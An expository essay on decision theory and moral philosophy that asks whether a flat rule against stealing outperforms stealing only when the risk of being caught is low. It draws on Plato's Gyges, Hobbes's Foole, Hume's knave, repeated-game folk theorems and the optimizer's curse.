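# Following a rule or judging each case: does never stealing beat stealing only when it is safe?

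## Never stealing and stealing only when it is safe

A person who could gain by doing something wrong can either always follow a rule against it or weigh the possible gain against the possible loss on each occasion and act on the result. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about which serves a person better, usually with theft or broken promises as the example. The question now belongs as much to decision theory (the study of how to choose well under uncertainty) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) as to ethics.

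A *policy* is a plan that specifies in advance what to do in every situation. A *flat rule* is a policy that forbids an act in every situation, such as never stealing. An *opportunist* judges each chance to steal separately and steals when the expected gain is positive. Opportunism is also a policy, since "steal whenever the expected gain is positive" covers every situation in advance. It differs from a flat rule because whether it permits the act depends on the details of the case.

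### A theft worth $100

Suppose that a theft brings in $100 and that getting caught costs $10,000. The thief keeps the $100 either way. The *expected value* of an act is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If p is the probability of getting caught, the expected value of the theft in dollars is

100 − 10,000 × p

which comes to zero when p is 0.01. The *break-even risk*, meaning the probability of being caught at which a theft's expected gain is zero, is therefore 1%. The opportunist steals below that figure and walks past above it.

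Now suppose half of all chances to steal are safe, with a 0.2% risk, and half are risky, with a 5% risk. A safe theft is worth $100 − $20 = $80, and a risky one is worth $100 − $500 = −$400. A person can either steal or not steal at each kind of chance, so there are four possible policies.

| Policy | At a safe chance | At a risky chance | Average per chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never steal | $0 | $0 | $0 |
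| Always steal | +$80 | −$400 | −$160 |
| Steal only when it is safe | +$80 | $0 | +$40 |
| Steal only when it is risky | $0 | −$400 | −$200 |

The perfect opportunist comes out an average of $40 ahead of the honest person per chance to steal. Over a hundred chances, that means about fifty thefts, with $5,000 taken and $1,000 in expected penalties. The probability of getting caught at least once in those fifty thefts is nearly 10%. That risk alone is no objection to the opportunist, since the $40 already accounts for it. But the result depends heavily on the $10,000 penalty, which has to stand for everything the thief would mind losing. If the penalty were $50,000, the break-even risk would drop to 0.2%, exactly the risk of a "safe" theft. With any higher penalty, a perfect opportunist in this world would never steal.

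### Why judging each case seems bound to win

The $40 lead does not depend on a lucky choice of numbers. Let x be the expected gain from stealing at some particular chance. Someone who always steals gets x. Someone who never steals gets 0. The opportunist gets x when it is positive and 0 when it is not, which mathematicians write as max(x, 0). On every single occasion max(x, 0) is at least as large as x and at least as large as 0, so its average over all occasions (written E) cannot fall below the average of either:

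E[max(x, 0)] ≥ max(E[x], 0)

In the example, the left side is 40 and the right side is the larger of −160 and 0. The two sides are equal only when all the chances fall on the same side of the break-even risk, in which case the opportunist does what the better flat rule requires. The opportunist beats both flat rules under any mix that includes chances of each kind, even if more than five in six were safe and "always steal" overtook "never steal".

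The algebra reflects the fact that someone who judges each case can copy any rule, even a complicated one such as "never steal from friends, or on weekdays". In each situation, they can do what the rule requires if that is the best act, and something better if it isn't. It looks as though a flat rule can at best tie with judging each case.

Decision theorists know a close relative of this argument as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and notes that Frank Ramsey had it in an unpublished note. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), gives a short proof. Someone who chooses without looking can at best pick the single act with the highest average payoff across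 all the possibilities, which is the maximum of an average. Someone who looks first can pick the best act in each case and so gets the average of the maxima, which is never lower. A person who follows a flat rule is like someone who chose once without looking, while the opportunist checks the risk every time.

### What the argument takes for granted

After setting out the proof, Schwarz calls its conclusion "clearly false" and gives counterexamples. The inequality is mathematically correct, but its left side may not describe what a real opportunist gets. Whether it does depends on several unstated assumptions in the theft example.

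The formula assumes, first, that the opportunist's estimates are right. Its x is the true expected gain, but a thief acts on a guess about it. A *miscalculation* is a wrong estimate of an act's gain, risk or cost, whether the error is random or biased. Mistaking a risky chance for a safe one costs $400, as much as five safe thefts bring in, whereas passing up a safe chance by mistake costs only $80.

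The sum must also count every later effect. If a theft today means that a supplier stops giving credit next year, the lost credit belongs in x, and a thief who counts only the fine gets x wrong. Looking into an opportunity to steal may itself have effects. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is. The information is free and true, but the reader does better without it because it spoils the novel. A would-be thief who asks when the guard goes off duty similarly makes the theft a little riskier by asking.

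Effects also don't always add up across occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with 1,001 settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to take the money. If he does so every time, he ends up in excruciating pain, which he would not have accepted for any fortune. He need not be mistaken about any single step, but his preferences run in a circle, because he prefers each setting to the one below it and yet finds the last far worse than the first. The inequality does not apply to him because it requires a fixed value for each occasion that can be summed, and no single number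 x can represent what a step is worth to him.

A further assumption is that nobody reacts to the policy itself. In the table, all four policies met the same chances to steal, half of them safe and half risky. Suppose instead that a shopkeeper hires only people who she thinks would never steal. The honest applicant gets a job and the opportunist does not, although the opportunist has stolen nothing. The two now face different sets of chances, so an inequality that compares policies over the same set no longer shows which of them does better. The shopkeeper is trying to read a *disposition*, a settled tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation. People are *translucent* if others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. A *predictor* is anyone who, like the shopkeeper, acts on a forecast of what the agent will do.

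Looking at more evidence can leave someone worse off if a predictor has already acted on whether they would look. In Schwarz's example, a predictor has put money into one of two boxes before someone chooses between them. If she expected the chooser to look out of the window first, to see whether it is raining, she put $1 in the black box. If she expected the chooser not to look, she put $2 in the white box. The chooser knows she is reliable and initially thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, the chooser takes the white box, for an expected $1. After looking, the chooser becomes confident that she predicted it and takes the black box, which was worth an expected 50 cents from the starting point. These valuations follow *causal decision theory*, the view that one should choose the act whose effects, from now on, are best in expectation. On these valuations, the chooser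 does better not to look, even though the rain has no bearing on what the boxes hold.

The last assumption is that the opportunist will want the same things later as now. Judging each case as it arises leaves the decision to a later self, who may want something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which people and other animals prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller, earlier one as it gets close. Its example is a woman who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence. This is a form of *time inconsistency*, in which the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to act on it. A common remedy is *precommitment*, a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it harder to take, such as handing back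 the key to the cash room. On the copying argument, precommitment should be pointless unless one of the assumptions fails, because an option one is free to ignore can do no harm.

Better calculation would fix some of these failures more than others. Someone who never miscalculated is the hard case for defenders of the flat rule, because that person would estimate every risk correctly and count every later effect. But a shopkeeper could still turn that person away for being willing to steal when it is safe.

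### The shepherd, the Foole and the knave

David Gauthier's *Three against Justice* (1982) compares three characters from the history of philosophy who speak for the opportunist. They do not all ask the same thing.

The oldest comes from Plato's *The Republic*. Glaucon, who wants Socrates to defend justice properly, tells of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns it inward. Gyges gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and predicts that both would behave alike. In the theft example, the ring sets p to zero, so every theft is worth the full $100.

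Glaucon then asks Socrates to compare an unjust man whom everyone thinks just with a just man whom everyone thinks unjust, and who is tortured and killed for it. The unjust man, like a good pilot or physician, knows what he can do and attempts nothing beyond it. Glaucon thus assumes a perfect opportunist who never miscalculates. He asks whether justice is worth anything to a just person who has no reputation for it.

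In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), the "Foole" denies that justice exists and maintains that it is reasonable to keep agreements when doing so benefits him and break them when it does not. The hard case is one in which the other party has already performed. Vanderschraaf (2009) explains in *The Invisible Foole* that the Foole then already has the benefit, so he would gain nothing further by doing his own part. Unlike the shepherd, the Foole has no magic, and his victim knows who broke the agreement. He asks why anyone should keep a promise after it has stopped being useful, and Hobbes answers by pointing to what someone who breaks a promise can expect from other people afterwards.

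The opportunist in the theft example most resembles the "sensible knave" in David Hume's *Conclusion* to *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but thinks the wisest person "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions." Charles Pigden says in *A 'Sensible Knave'?* that by "sensible" Hume mostly meant intelligent or level-headed. On Pigden's account, the knave reasons that society would collapse if everybody stole, but that his own thefts will not lead others to steal. He does not even set a bad example, since nobody finds out. So he keeps the benefits of a society that respects property and gains a little more by stealing. His challenge is the hardest to dismiss because he accepts nearly all of the case for honesty and disputes only the exceptions. Hume admitted that a man who felt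 the need of an answer would be difficult to satisfy, and relied mainly on most people's aversion to treachery.

Vanderschraaf argues with the shepherd as well as the other two, rather than setting him aside as a fable, because he thinks many real people can come quite close to the invisibility the ring gives. A robber in disguise on a badly lit street, or a buyer with a stolen credit card number, can be seen but is very hard to identify.

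### Three different questions

Much of the disagreement about these characters comes from treating three questions as one: which policy is best to have, which act is best now, and what is morally right.

The first two questions can have different answers even for someone who cares only about money. Suppose a clerk earns good wages in a job she got because her employer could see that she would never steal. One evening she is alone and could safely steal $80, and her wages are already in the bank. Those wages count in favour of never stealing if the question is which policy served her best. They do not count if the question is which act has the best effects from now on, because nothing she does tonight can undo them. Taking the money could therefore pay tonight even if she would have been worse off as an opportunist, so the past benefits of never stealing do not by themselves show that she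 should leave the money alone.

Whether stealing is wrong is a separate question from whether it benefits the thief. The $100 calculation leaves out the victim, and a person can believe theft is wrong at any level of risk and still wonder which policy would benefit them more. Hume kept the two questions apart, first explaining why people approve of virtue and then asking whether virtue is in a person's interest. Gregory Kavka later gave the name "reconciliation project" to the attempt to show that acting justly is compatible with prudence. Some moral philosophers see no need for this project. Vanderschraaf notes that a follower of Kant might hold that prudence must not motivate a moral choice at all, in which case it hardly matters whether honesty is in a person's interest.

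The moral question concerns both deeds and character. Hobbes called a man just if he takes all the care he can that his actions be just, and held that he remains just despite one or two lapses from sudden passion. An unjust man does not become just by holding back out of fear, because the apparent benefit of the act still governs his will. An opportunist who met only risky chances would go through life without stealing anything, and Hobbes would call him "guiltless" but not just.

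## Repeated dealings and the loss of reputation

Much of the practical case for honesty is that suppliers, employers and partners stop dealing with someone who has stolen. A good part of the advantage people credit to never stealing comes simply from counting the loss of these relationships as part of the penalty.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes answers the Foole, who has already received what he was promised, in two steps. First, it is unwise to do something that foreseeably tends to one's own destruction, even if an accident turns it to one's benefit. Second, the Foole should foresee that he will need allies, because nobody can survive by strength or wit alone where no government keeps the peace. A man who breaks an agreement in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. No group that unites for its own defence would take him in except "by the error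 of them that receive him", and he cannot reasonably count on that error.

The Foole considers only what he gives up by keeping his word. He should weigh that against the value of every later agreement from which others will exclude him if he breaks it. Vanderschraaf finds the same warning in Hume's *Treatise*, where anyone who makes a promise accepts the penalty of "never being trusted again in case of failure."

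Hobbes's reply to the Fool has an obvious gap. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, points out that it covers only people whom others can identify as having broken an agreement, and that Hobbes never asks what happens if the offender is safe. Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes knew this. The Latin edition of *Leviathan*, published some 17 years after the English one, drops the words about the offender declaring his view, which had drawn attention to the reply's weakest point. Kinch Hoekstra defends Hobbes by narrowing the claim to those who announce their willingness to cheat or cheat so blatantly that they might as well have announced it. The reply is then sound, but rather unambitious. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, thinks the Fool most worth arguing with expects to live a long time and is covert, since announcing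 such a policy would be plainly stupid. On other readings, Hobbes was not adding up consequences case by case. Gregory Kavka has the Fool choosing rules in the face of possible disaster, and Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, takes the reply as an unfinished argument for sometimes preventing oneself from being fully prudent later.

### What exclusion costs

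Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one who gets help first has no selfish reason to return it. The other foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests. If the farmers will deal with each other only once, their reasoning is hard to fault. Game theorists usually study a similar case, the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating.

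Repetition changes this. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each person, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. A *folk theorem* describes which outcomes self-interested players can sustain as equilibria when their dealings go on with no known end. Roughly, if the players give the future enough weight, they can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs that gives each of them at least as much as they could secure without the others' cooperation. John Nash found the first such result in 1950 but never published it, and the name comes from the years when game theorists discussed these results before anyone had published them. Vanderschraaf reads Hobbes's reply as an informal folk theorem, in which people keep agreements with those who have kept theirs and refuse everyone else.

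Suppose that an honest dealing earns 1 per round and that cheating earns 3 in the round in which it happens. After each round there is a probability w of another. If the community detects the cheating, nobody deals with the offender again, and the offender earns nothing from then on. Call the chance of detection q. With w at 0.95, someone who is always honest can expect

1 + w + w² + … = 1 / (1 − w) = 20

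and someone who cheats now and is honest afterwards can expect

3 + (1 − q) × w / (1 − w) = 3 + 19 × (1 − q)

Cheating gains 2 at once and puts 19 at risk. It therefore pays only if 2 is more than 19 × q, which means that q must be below

2 × (1 − w) / w = 2/19, or about 10.5%

This is the break-even risk, as in the $100 example, except that the penalty is now the lost dealings. Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, proves a more general condition that gives the same figure with these numbers. A cheat who faces a 30% chance of detection expects 16.3, which is less than the honest person's 20, but one who faces a 2% chance expects 21.6.

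| Chance of another round (w) | Future earnings at risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | None: cheating pays even if detection is certain |
| 0.80 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 22% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 10.5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2% |

Hobbes's reply is strongest in the bottom row, where people expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. It fails in the top row, which might describe a tourist market or a firm that everyone expects to close. The reply is also weaker when people deal with each other less often. A person who finds someone to deal with in only half the rounds loses half as much from exclusion, which doubles the break-even risk at w = 0.95 to about 21%.

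Accumulated risk is a reason to stop stealing only if each theft makes the next one riskier, perhaps because the victims talk to each other. Robson is right that frequent cheating carries a high statistical risk of detection. Someone who cheats in every round at a 2% risk each time has about a 29% chance of exposure before the dealings end on their own. But that person also expects to earn about 43.5, more than twice what an honest person expects. Cheating in every round breaks even with never cheating at the same 10.5% risk as a single theft, because the choice is the same in every round.

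The opportunist's plans for later rounds do affect the calculation. Suppose half the rounds offer a chance to cheat at a 2% risk and the other half at a 30% risk. An opportunist who cheats only at 2% has future earnings of about 32 to protect, compared with 19 for an honest person. With more to lose, the opportunist should turn down any risk above 6.3%. A good reputation is worth more to someone who means to exploit it, so a competent opportunist will look honest in more cases than the simple threshold suggests.

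Cheating may also harm the cheat psychologically. Robson argues that cheats suffer guilt, most sharply at the start, and risk becoming intolerably pessimistic about how far they can trust anyone else. If guilt takes away 1 of the 2 units that cheating gains, the break-even risk at w = 0.95 drops to 5.3%. If it takes away both, cheating is not worth any risk. But it is unclear how much guilt experienced cheats feel, and Robson expects it to fade with practice.

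### Who counts as innocent, and who knows it

In these calculations, q is the chance that the whole community learns who cheated. The victim may know at once, but in the 2007 model a victim who cannot point to a public finding of guilt keeps dealing with the cheat, because refusing someone everyone else thinks is innocent may make the victim look guilty too. Exclusion therefore depends on a shared and reliable way to tell the innocent from the guilty.

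Vanderschraaf calls the basic policy the Humean strategy. Its followers keep their agreements with innocent people but not with guilty ones. Everyone starts out innocent and becomes guilty by cheating someone innocent. In the stricter 2007 version, a person also becomes guilty by dealing with the guilty. Without a rule like this, a trader could profit from doing business with a known cheat and leave the punishing to others. The 2007 model also lets people boycott each other, so that punishing an offender looks different from committing an offence. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, the only way to punish is to break an agreement, and an onlooker might mistake the punisher for a cheat.

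People who follow this strategy never forgive an offence, which is a serious defect when people make mistakes. If everyone has even a tiny chance of slipping in each round, eventually everyone is guilty and nobody deals with anyone. Robert Sugden studied a milder policy under which offenders regain their innocence by keeping their agreements a set number of times, even though others need not keep agreements with them in the meantime. He proved that sufficiently patient people can sustain this policy as an equilibrium, and that it remains the best reply to itself when everyone occasionally errs. However, it requires better records, because people must know when an offence took place as well as who committed it.

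Forgiveness also makes cheating less risky. If the community in the worked example shut a cheat out for ten rounds and then took them back, a detected cheat would lose about 7.6 instead of 19, and the break-even risk would rise from 10.5% to 26%. A community that forgives in order to survive its own mistakes has to accept some cheating that a harsher one would deter.

Vanderschraaf's example of a system of records that works is consumer credit, in which lenders report to credit bureaus and merchants accept cards only from people in good standing. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modeled an older system at medieval trade fairs. In their model, a merchant with a complaint pays a judge to rule on it, and a merchant whom the judge finds guilty must make restitution or lose access to the fair. Later work showed that cooperation in this model survives mistaken judgments if they are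 rare.

Gossip is much less reliable. Richard Gaylord and Louis D'Andria built a computer simulation in which people wander around a grid, deal with those they meet, and swap blacklists of known cheats. Half of them follow the Humean strategy and half cheat whenever they can. The honest half pulls steadily ahead, as Hobbes's argument would suggest, but everyone in this simulation tells the truth, including the cheats. Vanderschraaf reran it with cheats who broke only a third of their agreements and then blacklisted their victims. These cheats stayed ahead throughout the 500 rounds, because honest people who heard the lies punished the victims, who became outcasts.

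The result depends on the settings. When the lying cheats broke three-quarters of their agreements, they had lost their lead by the 600th round of a longer run. They also eventually fell behind when they made up only a quarter of the population. When 95% of the people were cheats, even truthful cheats did better than the honest few. The simulations show that the success of gossip depends on who spreads it, and that a cheat can sometimes do better by blaming the victim than by hiding. But they include only two fixed types of people and no newcomers, so they cannot show how well gossip would work in a real town.

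### A cheat nobody can identify

Vanderschraaf's *Invisible Foole* takes up the case that Hobbes avoided. The Foole now owns the shepherd's ring, which can also make him look like someone else. He can enter an agreement disguised as another person and vanish when his turn comes to perform. Under a forgiving policy, the community then punishes the person he impersonated. The Foole cares only about things like money and labour, so telling him that injustice corrupts his soul is no use. Any reason for him to be honest has to come from how others will behave.

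One answer is that the ring might stop working. Vanderschraaf imagines a community that forgives ordinary offenders but never forgives anyone it discovers to have cheated with a ring. In every round there is some chance that the community discovers past uses. If that chance is high enough and people care enough about the future, the Foole does better by not using the ring.

On the numbers used above, deterring the Foole from using the ring takes a surprisingly high chance of exposure, 10.5% per round. If he used it once and was honest ever after, a chance of only 0.6% per round would make the theft a mistake, because he would be risking all his later earnings. But the punishment for a hundred thefts is the same as for one, so once he has used the ring he has no reason to stop and may as well use it in every round. At a 5% chance of exposure, a single use leaves him with about 12, compared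 with 20 for honesty and about 31 for using the ring in every round.

The other answer accepts that the ring never fails. Nobody can punish the Foole directly, but his victims may stop trusting people in general. In this version, everyone begins by cooperating. Each time someone meets a cheat, they may lose patience for good and refuse to cooperate with anybody. They then drive others to do the same, until cooperation collapses and the Foole has nobody left to exploit. Hobbes made a similar point that rebels who seize power teach others to seize it from them.

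Spreading distrust can sustain cooperation in principle, but it is fragile. Deb and colleagues (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games With Anonymous Random Matching*, proved that sufficiently patient players can keep cooperating with strangers they cannot identify, without any record-keeping or communication. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, considered anonymous players some of whom may always take the same action. Under a mild condition on how many such players there might be, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes impossible. Vanderschraaf's version shows why. If one person in the community cheats constantly, cooperation will collapse anyway, and the Foole may as well take what he can before it does. A community that has survived its existing thieves must be slower to lose trust than this, so one more theft probably won't bring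 it down.

Vanderschraaf calls both answers inconclusive. The Foole has no particular reason to expect such relentless punishment, and Vanderschraaf admits that historical cases in which the mighty fell and suffered for their past injustices are weak evidence that the Foole should expect it. His later book, *Strategic justice*, returns to the problem and combines social sanctions with goods that only a just person can have.

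### Last rounds, bad equilibria and large crowds

Even the ordinary Foole, who has no ring, can object that dealings come to an end. Suppose everyone knows that nobody will ever take part in more than a million agreements. Rational people will cheat in the last one, because no later agreements depend on their reputation. Since they will cheat in the last one anyway, they have no reason to keep the one before, and so on back to the first. Kavka and Brian Skyrms both pressed this objection. It needs very strong assumptions, because everybody must know the limit, know that everybody else knows it, and so on, and the same must hold for their rationality. Real people do not seem to reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions informal experiments by Howard Raiffa, around 1950, in which neither trained nor untrained subjects behaved as the argument predicts.

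A more practical worry is that someone may know, when others don't, that a dealing is their last. Robson describes a man with three months to live who can break a contract undetected and spend the money on something that matters to him. For him w is close to zero, whatever it is for everyone else. The same is true of an employee who is about to emigrate, if no reports of their conduct will follow them. Reputation gives such people little reason to be honest, even though others may still be relying on them.

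The folk theorem also supports many outcomes besides honesty. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that the standard requirement that players behave rationally at every point rules out almost no behaviour observable over any finite stretch of an endlessly repeated game. Universal cheating is also an equilibrium, as are arrangements in which some people regularly exploit others, who put up with it because a breakdown would leave them worse off. Vanderschraaf concludes that honesty can be consistent with prudence, but Hobbes needed to show that prudence requires it.

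This makes the Foole's problem partly one of evidence. In a town where everyone keeps their agreements, people may be ready to shun the first person who cheats, or they may be honest unconditionally and keep dealing with him as before. The Foole should be honest if they would shun him, and cheat every time if they would not. He cannot find out which is true just by watching honest people deal with each other, because they behave the same either way until someone cheats.

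The simplest objection, from Hume's knave, is that a single theft makes no difference in a large society. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, partly support him. They let the size of the group, the patience of its members and the amount of public information about their actions all vary together. If the group grows much faster than patience and information can make up for, its members behave almost as if there were no future. The outcome depends, roughly, on the amount of information per person.

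How the group uses its information matters just as much. If a community looks only at a total, such as the stock missing from a shared warehouse, and punishes everyone when the total is bad, one person's theft rarely decides whether the punishment happens. The penalty therefore has to be enormous to affect anyone's choice. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the patience people need for this to work rises roughly exponentially with the size of the group. Random checks on individuals work far better, and over most of the range they studied, no other way of monitoring with the same amount of information does much better. In the worked example, accurately auditing 11 people in every hundred each round would be enough to deter cheating, however large the community. The knave is right that his theft will not make society collapse, but the risk of being audited can still deter him.

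*Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) models people who belong to a small group inside a larger one. Under a range of realistic conditions in the model, concern for reputation in the small group undermines cooperation in the large one. An official who gives jobs to relatives, for example, may be protecting their reputation where it matters most to them.

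### Why the opportunist can accept all of this

No player in these models has to follow a rule for its own sake. Vanderschraaf proves his theorems for opportunists who maximise their own expected payoff, including future payoffs, and honesty is stable only when it is the more profitable act at every round. As long as others react only to what a person has done, and not to character that they can read beforehand, lost dealings reduce the expected gain x from stealing, just as a fine would. Stealing only when x is positive then yields max(x, 0), which is still at least as large as the 0 from never stealing.

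Someone who follows the flat rule and a well-informed opportunist would therefore both refuse a theft with a 30% risk of detection. At 2%, only the opportunist would steal, and the rule-follower forgoes 1.6 for a single missed chance and 23.5 for a lifetime of them. In a community with long memories and good audits, risks that low may hardly ever come up, and an observer could then watch both people for years without telling them apart. A thief who counts only today's fine would steal at 30% as well, and might be better off never stealing. But learning to count the lost dealings would be better still for that thief, who would then refuse the theft at 30% and still commit the one at 2%.

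## Misjudging the risk of being caught

So far we have assumed that the opportunist knows the risk of every theft. A real thief has to guess it, so how well "steal only when it is safe" works depends on how accurate those guesses are.

### How many mistakes it takes

In the basic example, half of all chances to steal are safe, with an average gain of $80, and half are risky, with an average loss of $400. Suppose now that a thief mistakes each kind for the other with probability e. The thief takes a safe chance with probability 1 − e and a risky one with probability e, so the average per chance, in dollars, is

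½ × 80 × (1 − e) − ½ × 400 × e = 40 − 240e

Never stealing still yields $0. The opportunist does no better than that once the error rate, e, reaches 40/240, or one in six. A thief who judges the risk correctly nine times out of ten makes $16 per chance on average, but one who is right only eight times out of ten loses $8.

The limit is much lower if safe chances are rare. If only one in ten is safe, the average becomes

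0.1 × 80 × (1 − e) − 0.9 × 400 × e = 8 − 368e

and the honest person does better once e is above about 2.2%.

| Error rate (e) | Average per chance, half of them safe | Average per chance, one in ten safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$40.00 | +$8.00 |
| 2% | +$35.20 | +$0.64 |
| 5% | +$28.00 | −$10.40 |
| 10% | +$16.00 | −$28.80 |
| 20% | −$8.00 | −$65.60 |

In general, judging each case beats never stealing only as long as

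e / (1 − e) < (share of safe chances × gain from a safe theft) / (share of risky chances × loss from a risky theft)

The larger the loss in the denominator of that fraction, the lower the thief's error rate must be for stealing to be profitable. If a risky theft lost only $80, anyone who did better than a coin toss would profit in the half-and-half world. If risky thefts carried a 20% risk of being caught instead of 5%, each would lose $1,900, and the thief would profit only with an error rate below 4%.

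When safe chances to steal are rare, even a good judge of risk can be wrong about half of the thefts they commit, because there are many risky chances to mistake for safe ones. If ten of a hundred chances are safe, a thief who is right 90% of the time recognises nine of the safe ones but also mistakes nine of the ninety risky ones for safe. Half of the eighteen thefts then carry a 5% risk of being caught, and the thief loses an average of $160 per theft.

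The two kinds of mistake need not be equally common. Let a be the probability of mistaking a risky chance for a safe one, and b the probability of mistaking a safe chance for a risky one. If half the chances are safe, the average gain per chance is 40 − 40b − 200a dollars. A nervous thief who passes up half of the safe chances but takes only 2% of the risky ones makes $16 per chance, the same as a thief who misjudges 10% of each kind. Nervousness lowers a but raises b, while better information lowers both.

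### Why the safest-looking chances mislead

A thief whose errors in estimating the risk of being caught cancel out can still lose money on average by stealing. Suppose every theft in a town carries a 2% risk and loses the thief $100 on average. A thief estimates the risk as 0.5% half the time and 3.5% the other half, so the estimates average the true 2%. But the thief steals only when the estimate is 0.5%, expecting to gain $50 on average, and instead loses an average of $100 per theft. The overestimates don't offset these losses, because the thief doesn't steal when the estimate is high.

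The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with ten options the highest averages 1.54 (Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*).

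Suppose a thief estimates the expected gain from robbing each of ten equally guarded shops, with errors that have a standard deviation of $50. On average, the most promising shop will look $77 better than it is. With only three shops, the figure would be about $43, so the more shops a thief compares, the more he tends to overestimate the gain from the one he picks.

The thief chooses the shop with the highest estimated value. That estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best shop, but the chosen shop is worth no more. The thief must therefore overestimate the chosen shop by at least as much as the truly best one. Since the overestimate for the truly best shop averages zero, the overestimate for the chosen shop averages zero or more.

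The curse is weaker when the options really differ in value. If three shops differ in true value by steps of $50, the same thief picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates the chosen shop by about $27. With steps of $100, the thief is right 92% of the time and overrates the chosen shop by about $10. These figures follow from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. An error in the original simulation had made both overestimates look less than half as large.

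A person can overestimate the value of a choice and still be right to make it. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman considers a long series of separate two-way decisions, much like the thief's, and points out that the decisions may be good even when the estimate of their total value is too high. In the half-and-half world, a thief with a 10% error rate expects $80 from every theft that looks safe and gets $32 on average, but is still right to steal. If only one chance in ten is safe, the same thief still expects $80 but loses $160 on average. The thief is comparing an uncertain estimate with the known result of walking away, so a little too much optimism can change the decision.

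Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker starts from what is known about such options in general (the *prior*) and lets the estimate of a particular option shift that belief only as far as the estimate is reliable. If one opportunity in ten is safe, the odds that a given opportunity is safe start at 1 to 9. Suppose the thief judges safe and risky opportunities correctly 90% of the time. A safe opportunity is then nine times as likely to be judged safe as a risky one, so a favourable judgement raises the odds to even. But stealing is worthwhile only if the thief is more than five-sixths sure that the opportunity is safe, so a thief who makes this correction will pass up an opportunity that seems safe.

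Smith and Winkler expected errors shared by all the estimates to reduce the disappointment that comes from choosing the highest one, since a mistake that raises every estimate equally does not change which is highest. Such a mistake won't affect a thief's choice among shops, but it can affect the decision whether to steal at all. If the thief underestimates how often the police follow up reports, every shop in town looks safer than it is.

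### Adding up many small risks

Someone who steals 200 times at a 0.2% risk each time has about a 33% chance of getting caught at least once. As with the fifty thefts in the first example, the thief's average gain, here $16,000, already accounts for this risk.

The accumulated risk gives a new reason to stop only if being caught costs more than the thief counted each time, or if stealing changes the risk of later thefts. Suppose the $10,000 covers the fine and the lawyer, but a conviction would also end a career worth $60,000. The break-even risk is then 100/70,000, or about 0.14%, so even the first theft at 0.2% is a mistake, with an average loss of $40. If anything, repetition makes the average theft slightly less bad, because the thief can lose the career only once. The 33% figure may still help the thief notice the omission, since a one-in-three chance of losing a career is easier to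 imagine than a 0.2% chance.

Penalties that rise with each conviction are a partial exception. Someone who steals 200 times, with a 0.2% chance of being caught each time, has about a 6% chance of being caught at least twice, and the second time might mean prison. The exception is only partial because a thief who recalculates after being caught once can stop stealing.

Carelessness is a better reason to worry about the long run. Suppose the risk of being caught starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every theft, because the thief gets lazy about checking for cameras. A thief who notices the increase will stop after about 80 thefts, with an average total profit of $3,240. One who doesn't notice will, on average, have lost all of that profit by the 161st theft and be $3,900 behind by the 200th.

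Robson defends Hobbes by arguing that the Fool breaks more agreements once his guilt has faded, which raises his statistical risk of being caught, and that he becomes less able to control himself or hide what he has done. Robson compares him to the habitual liar described by the philosopher Sissela Bok, whose distorted conscience makes it hard to resist the next lie. The statistical part of the argument has the same weakness as the 33% figure. The loss of control is a real disadvantage, because it makes each later offence riskier.

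However, Robson concedes that some Fools gain valuable experience by cheating often, and that this may offset the extra risk. If practice lowers the risk of each theft faster than habit raises it, the thief benefits in the long run. Robson replies that nobody can know in advance how cheating will change them, so a rational person might treat the danger of becoming rash as decisive. That danger certainly counts against stealing, but calling it decisive requires some idea of how likely and how serious the change is. A person who cannot predict the change at all has no better grounds for assuming the worst than for assuming that practice will help.

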